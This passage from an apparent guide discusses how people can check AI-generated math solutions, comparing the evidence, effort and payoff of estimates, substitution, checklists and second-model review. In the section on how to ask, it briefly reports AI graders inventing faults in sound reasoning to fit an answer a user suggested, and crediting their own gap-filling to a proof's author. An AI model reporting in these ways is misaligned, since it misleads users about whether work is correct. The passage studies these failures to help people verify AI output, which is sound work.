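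These rates are less impressive than they look, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Even if all the students had misjudged the one sound solution, they would still have missed 18% of the flawed ones. If they had all judged it correctly, they would have missed 29%. The students had all taken mathematics beyond high school, and they knew that they were there to find errors. (Interactive layouts, such as a diagram of the steps, raised accuracy to between 81% and 86%, but users can't add these to a chatbot themselves.)

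### Warnings and explanations

A general warning requires nothing of the user and applies to any question. But most people would learn little from it, since 70% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents already thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents reacted much more favourably to "Verify the results" than to a reminder that AI can make mistakes, and some wanted to know how to verify them. In Virk and Liu's study, the closest test of a warning on AI answers, participants still missed many errors.

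Users can roughly estimate how often an AI makes errors on a type of problem by giving it several problems of that type whose answers they already know. This test can reveal frequent errors, but it can't establish that errors are very rare, because even 20 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

Explaining each step also needs no equipment, but it works only if the reader knows the rules the steps should follow. Virk and Liu's participants did something similar when they restated the methods, although restating is closer to paraphrasing than to self-explanation. In a second survey, 18 new participants read analyses with clearly separated steps. Their descriptions of the methods were more complete than those in the first survey, but detection improved substantially for only one flaw, which was that the AI had tried a single price. Eight of nine people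 noticed it when they saw only the steps, compared with four of nine when each step also came with two alternative methods.

Describing a method more fully did little to help people find its errors. The clearer layout may still be worth having, and users can get it by asking the AI to number its steps and put one operation in each.

Unlike a textbook, an AI can also explain a step on request, but its explanation can make errors harder to notice. It is safer to ask for the general rule behind the step and test that rule on easy numbers. If an AI justifies 3(x + 5) = 3x + 5 by a rule, the reader can try x = 2. The left side is 21 and the right side is 11, so the rule is wrong.

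### Attempts and checklists

Attempting the problem first is easy to arrange with an AI because the user decides when to ask, but people often turn to an AI for problems they can't solve. The experiments described earlier mostly tested this check on recommendations, such as which ingredient to replace in a meal, so they are only indirect evidence about worked solutions.

A user who can't solve the whole problem can at least write the first equation. For example, if a shirt costs $60 after a 25% discount, the user might write 0.75x = 60, where x is the original price, because the customer pays 75% of it. If the AI's solution instead starts from x − 0.25(60) = 60, the user can see which step to question before calculating anything.

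When a user works through a routine question in full and gets a different answer from the AI, the disagreement is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI gets one problem in 100 wrong, the user gets one in five wrong, and they never make the same mistake. Their answers will differ on about 21 problems in 100, and the AI will be wrong on only one of those. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to substitute both answers back into the problem before rejecting the AI's.

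The four-item checklist given earlier for quantitative answers suits AI answers unchanged. Its first item is to check whether the final number is what the problem asked for. That would have helped with the price analysis, which half of Virk and Liu's participants accepted although it did not do what the task specified. Shakiba and Chaffey's students seem to have made a similar check without a checklist, since most of their objections were about how well the output suited the task. Comparing the given numbers with the original problem is just as easy when an AI wrote the answer.

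Novices will find it harder to check the steps, for the reasons already given. A checklist is also unlikely to reveal everything an answer leaves out. For an analysis of sales peaks, a reader can sensibly add the question "What does this answer assume?", but they still have to think of holidays as a possible cause. The checklist experiments described earlier used material such as program code and heart traces, so they show how checklists perform in general, not how much they help when an AI wrote the text.

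### Substitution and estimates

Substituting the answer back into the problem suits AI answers best, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the steps sound. Users can do this on their own whenever the answer is a value that has to satisfy stated conditions.

It can even expose a wrong step behind a right answer, as in this solution from a benchmark of linear equations by Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*:

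1. 4x + 7 = 2x − 5
2. 2x + 7 = −5
3. 2x = −10
4. x = −6

Substituting −6 into every line exposes the error, which checking only the original equation would miss. The value satisfies lines 1 and 2 but not line 3, where 2x would have to be −10 but is −12. This takes no more algebra than the ordinary check, but it works only when the lines are equations in the same unknown.

For other methods, users can change the numbers. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) advises people who write questions to check whether a known mistake happens to give the right answer, and to choose different values if it does. A user can test an AI's method in the same way with a special-case check. The user needs to follow the written steps exactly, because an AI that solves the new case from scratch may use a different method.

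Readers can use an estimate to check any numerical answer that they can compare with something familiar. The evidence on estimates described earlier comes mainly from calculators and simple predictions, but estimates could also have helped Virk and Liu's participants. In one analysis, sales forecasts were judged by their mean squared error, which was about 133,936,095. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results."

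The AI's explanation defined this figure as the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales. Its square root is about 11,600, so the forecasts were typically off by roughly that amount. Anyone who knew the company's usual weekly sales could then judge whether that error was acceptable. But the participants would have had to think of taking the square root themselves, because the explanation didn't include that step.

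### Asking a model to check

Users can also ask the same AI, or a different one, to look for errors. A few of Kelley and colleagues' respondents already compared answers from several AI tools. But in 2025, results from using AI to find errors in mathematics were not very promising. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that GPT-4o located the first false step in 54% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 39% of flawed solutions to harder ones. Giving it a correct solution raised these figures only to 64% and 44%.

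Models have since improved a great deal. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* tested Gemini 3 Flash on competition mathematics from the dataset that supplied Srivatsa and colleagues' harder problems. The model detected 93.5% of reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. These figures are for detecting errors, not locating them. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 located the first unsupported step in 82.5% of artificial reasoning problems.

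*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in incorrect solutions, and a second model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled locations. This suggests that the errors GPT-6 Astra points out are usually real, but it doesn't show how many it missed.

Results are worse on very difficult material. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge AI-written, university-level proofs, selected to be plausible and hard to judge. The table shows some of their results beside those for the judges in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, who had no answer key. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

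| Model and material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, proofs | 73% | 21% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, proofs | 38% | 4% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, proofs | 49% | 6% | 1.53 |
| Claude Fable 5, physics | 73% | 4% | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, physics | 77% | 18% | 1.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, physics | 97% | 92% | 0.49 |

GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, mainly because it objected more readily. The two were about equally good at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. If half the proofs were flawed, an objection from Claude Opus 4.8 would be right 91% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. But only 61% of the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be sound, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the largest share of flawed proofs in the table but was the least useful, because it objected to nearly everything.

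Models can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, as undergraduates do. GPT-5.5's hit rate fell from 73% to 55% when Kong and colleagues required its explanation to agree with the experts' as well.

Smaller models can reject valid solutions that use unusual steps, an error that a novice would find hard to notice. Mazdarani and Toxtli tested three models that people can download and run themselves. All three accepted more than 90% of sound solutions to linear equations when the steps were standard, but rejected between 76% and 85% when the steps were valid but unusual, such as doubling both sides first. A user who substituted the answer back into the equation would at least see that the answer was right.

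### How to ask

The wording of the request can change the verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini graded the same proof 16 times with each of two prompt templates. Its average grade was 2.9 out of 7 with one template and 7 with the other, while the human grade was 1. Asking the model to be strict does not reliably fix this. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) that a prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading made models reject many sound proofs.

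Naik and colleagues also found that models sometimes overlook an error by repeating the faulty reasoning and approving it, and sometimes by filling a gap with their own argument and crediting it to the proof's author, as the interviewer did in Selden and Selden's study. One prompt they tested makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof, and then to call it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. Users could easily do the same, though no single prompt caught all the errors.

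It is also better not to tell the model which answer to expect unless that answer is certain. Yeadon and colleagues told judges that the wrong answers in flawed solutions were correct, and the judges flagged those solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When the judges were given a wrong answer as the correct one, they flagged sound solutions that conflicted with it 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new objections they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. If a user writes "I got 22/3, is this right?", the model may judge the answer rather than the reasoning and invent a fault in the steps.

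Asking again in the same conversation seems the least useful option. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. A review in a new conversation was more accurate than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review in the original. All these reviews found less than 30% of the planted errors. Mathematics may be different, but *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also reports that a model's check of its own answers helped on some kinds of question and could miss a fluent false answer on others.

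A different model may find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same material, paired a review by the original model in a new conversation with a review by another model. Together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original.

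Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A model's objection is most useful to novices when they ask for something simple to verify. For the flawed proof about primes, a good objection would include the counterexample 9, which anyone can confirm in a few seconds. If the model identifies a step but the fault isn't visible there, the earlier steps are worth reading too. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 solved a problem correctly and found a real mistake in step 5 of a flawed solution, but the solution had already gone wrong in step 2.

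## What does each check cost in effort, and when is it worth it?

Confirming a counterexample takes a few seconds, while working through every step of a long proof can take longer than most people will spend. Checks also take mental effort and knowledge, and extra time can't make up for missing knowledge. The student who spent nearly six minutes on the minimum problem still didn't think to compare the equality conditions. Most checks also wrongly reject some correct solutions, and the reader then has to look again, ask someone else or give up a correct answer.

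### Measured times and effort

In the most relevant timing data, from Zhou and colleagues' study, undergraduates took an average of 65 seconds (standard deviation 41) to judge an AI's solution to a grade-school word problem, written as plain text in four to seven steps. They averaged 58 to 60 seconds with interactive layouts, but none was significantly faster than plain text.

Reading the steps isn't always worth the time. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 university students to judge an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to competition-level problems. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use paper or a calculator. But all of them had passed a screening test in spotting AI errors, and novices who can't work out the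 answer may need the steps more.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured both effort and time for checking facts rather than calculations. They had 162 people judge answers an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

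| Material for checking | Seconds per answer | Workload rating (0 to 20) | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 11.6 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 9.7 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 9.5 | 40% | 2% |

(The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

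People who relied on the AI explanation took 20 seconds less per answer than people who used the whole article, but they missed more than twice as many errors. Sensitivity was similar in all three groups (d′ between 1.8 and 2.0), so the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers. A check can therefore save time by making people less likely to object.

Better evidence can also save time. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that shows people interactive evidence for answers found by a web-browsing AI. People who used it reached correct answers faster and reported less effort. The timings cover only the tasks people got right, so they don't show whether the tool helped people catch more errors.

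None of these experiments timed people substituting an answer back, making an estimate or explaining each step to themselves. There is also no measurement of the total time checking takes for someone who checks AI solutions all day. The nearest figure comes from a study cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot.

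Checking a sample of the steps also takes more work as solutions get longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) works this out for an answer that is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. A reader who never misjudges a claim and finds nothing wrong can be 80% sure the answer is sound after checking five claims out of ten. If there are 80 claims, they have to check 40. Substituting the final answer back into the problem takes the same amount of work however many steps led to it.

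### People check more when checking is easier

Many people accept an AI's errors because checking seems like too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports five studies with 731 people, done before today's chatbots existed. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

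When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where checking whether the path crossed a wall was much easier than solving the maze. Accuracy also rose, so people weren't just rejecting more suggestions.

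Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow than a highlighted line showing the same path, and people accepted more wrong suggestions with them. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

Higher pay also helped in the largest mazes, where 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. The gift-card draw in the calculator experiments had no such effect.

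Vasconcelos and colleagues also offered people a choice between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They adjusted the lower offer to find how much people would give up for the explanation. In medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions, which shows that people will pay a little to make checking easier.

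Mazes are unusually easy to check because anyone can see a line cross a wall. In algebra, a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell a false step from a true one by looking. Users can still apply the finding by asking an AI for something easy to check, such as a list of conditions its answer must satisfy.

### A rule for deciding

A check is worth making when its expected benefit is greater than the effort it takes:

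p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·A > c

- **p** is the chance that the solution contains an error.
- **h** is the check's hit rate.
- **L** is the loss that the reader avoids by catching an error.
- **f** is the check's false-alarm rate.
- **A** is the cost of a false alarm, such as the time spent replacing a correct answer.
- **c** is the cost of the effort, in the same units as L and A.

The first part of the formula is the average loss the check prevents by catching errors, and the second is the average loss it causes through false alarms. L can be less than the full damage an error would do, because a reader who catches an error may not find a better answer. Most of McDonnell and Mullally's genetics students who replaced a wrong answer did not find a clearly better one.

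In an invented example, 5% of solutions contain an error, and a check catches 60% of the flawed solutions but wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. Each false alarm costs $5. The check takes three minutes, which the reader values at $0.75, or $15 an hour.

If an undetected error would cost $200, the expected gain before effort is

0.05 × 0.6 × 200 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 6 − 0.475 ≈ 5.5

This is well above 0.75, so the check is worth doing. If the error would cost only $5, the first term falls to 0.15 and the result is about −0.33, so the check would lose money even if it took no effort. With these figures, the check is worth doing if the error would cost more than about $41.

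The error rate matters just as much. With $200 at stake, the check is not worth doing if fewer than about 1% of solutions are flawed. If one solution in 1,000 were flawed, which is close to the error rate in the UK tutoring trial, the check would be worth doing only if the loss were more than about $2,080.

The rule compares checking a solution with accepting it unchecked, but a reader can also ignore the solution and get an answer elsewhere. Suppose this costs $5, the same as a false alarm. Doing it every time would gain an average of 0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 5 = $5.25, slightly more than the $4.78 gained from the check after subtracting the cost of effort. When the stakes are high and a reliable answer is cheap, a mediocre check may not be worth making. A check that caught 95% of errors and wrongly flagged only 5% of sound solutions would be better than both options, gaining about $8.50 after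 effort.

Simpler versions of the rule appear in research on when people should review a machine's work. If a check never makes a mistake, it is worth doing whenever p is greater than c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives an example in which the chance of a fault is 30%, so review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also allows for errors that remain after human review. It concludes that no single level of confidence is right for every item, because mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how much they cost to check.

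### Why people skip checks that would pay

Making the three-minute check on 100 solutions, with $200 at stake on each, would take five hours. On average, it would catch three errors, miss two, and raise nine or ten false alarms, saving about $480 after all costs. But because about 97 of the 100 checks would catch nothing, there is a 40% chance that the first 30 would catch no errors, which could easily convince someone that checking is a waste of time.

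Someone who never checks avoids three minutes of immediate effort each time. Five of the 100 solutions will be wrong, but the consequences may appear much later, or the person may never trace them to the solution.

Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, based on earlier research rather than a new experiment. They argue that working with generative AI requires a lot of metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A reader checking an algebra step has to judge both whether the step is right and how far to trust their own algebra. The second judgment adds effort and is easy to get wrong.

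Tankelevitch and colleagues describe two findings about how time affects people's judgment of answers. The longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less confident they needed to be to settle for an answer, even when they could say "I don't know". People also judged answers as more likely to be correct when the answers appeared sooner after the question. AI answers are often long, which makes them tiring to check, and they appear quickly, which may make them seem more reliable. Tankelevitch and colleagues present these effects on AI users as questions for research.

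In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and used a browser extension to record the pages people visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult these sites, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no significant difference. Most people therefore seem to have followed a habit instead of responding to signs of an error.

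Participants had little financial reason to do more, since each question was worth 10 pence, or about 29 seconds at the study's hourly rate. Effort is also wasted on a check that rarely catches errors. Searching the web didn't predict more accurate answers, possibly because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions with misleading search results.

People may also skip a check because they don't feel able to make it. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86% of participants felt able to verify an AI's solutions to simple problems, but only 59% felt this way about complex ones. These percentages don't show how many participants could actually verify the solutions.

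Since signs of an error are unreliable, it makes more sense to decide in advance what to check. For example, a user might check every calculation that affects a payment or a medicine dose, however good the answer looks.

### Comparing the checks

The table lists the checks roughly from least to most effort for a solution of about half a page. "M" marks an entry based on measurements and "J" marks a judgment.

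| Check | Time | Knowledge needed | Errors it is best at catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the question and given numbers | 10–20 seconds (J) | Almost none (J) | Wrong question answered, miscopied numbers (J) |
| Check the units | 10–30 seconds (J) | The units of each quantity (J) | Quantities combined wrongly (J) |
| Estimate the answer | 10–60 seconds (J) | Rough arithmetic, realistic values (J) | Large numerical errors (M) |
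| Substitute the answer back | 1–2 minutes (J) | Arithmetic, what the problem means (J) | Wrong final values (J) |
| Ask another AI model | 1–2 minutes, including checking its objection (J) | Enough to check the objection (J) | False steps (M) |
| Read the steps | About 65 seconds for simple problems (M) | The rules behind the steps (J) | False steps in simple problems (M) |
| Explain each step | Often longer than reading (M) | The rules behind the steps (J) | Steps with no justification (J) |
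| Use a checklist | 2–5 minutes (J) | Depends on the questions (J) | Kinds of error named on the list (M) |
| Test a special case | 2–5 minutes (J) | A case with a known result (J) | Faulty general methods (J) |
| Solve the problem independently | 5 minutes or more (J) | How to solve it (J) | Errors the reader doesn't repeat (J) |

Some of the measured entries are indirect. The entry for estimates is based on how often students noticed a calculator's mistakes without being asked to estimate. The time for explaining comes from Bisra's review of learning experiments, and the checklist entry comes from Baker's work on prose. The 65 seconds for reading steps would be far too short for a difficult proof.

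### Which check to make first

It usually makes sense to start with the easiest check and stop when the next one is no longer worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar idea in a model of people delegating work to AI. In the model, early checks catch obvious errors, and deeper ones, such as redoing the calculation, take more effort.

A solution that has passed a check is less likely to contain an error. With the invented figures above, passing the three-minute check lowers the chance of an error from 5% to about 2.3%. A second check is therefore less likely to find an error, and it is most useful if it catches errors that the first one misses. For example, substitution shows that $75 is wrong in the shirt problem, even though that answer passes a rough estimate.

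*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a policy for AI systems that check reasoning. The system accepts a result if its score on a quick check is above an upper cut-off, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and runs a stronger check only if the score falls in between. A person can do much the same by rejecting an answer that clearly breaks a condition, accepting one that passes when little is at stake, and checking further when the result is unclear or an error would be serious.

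If only $5 is at stake, even a 15-second check that catches 60% of errors is worth doing only if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 2% of correct solutions. Comparing the given numbers might be that reliable, but judging unfamiliar steps almost certainly isn't. With $200 at stake, it is worth going on to check by substitution and then to check the steps.

Effort is only one factor in the order of the checks. Someone who plans to estimate the answer or solve the problem should do so before seeing the solution, even though solving the problem takes more effort than any other check in the table.
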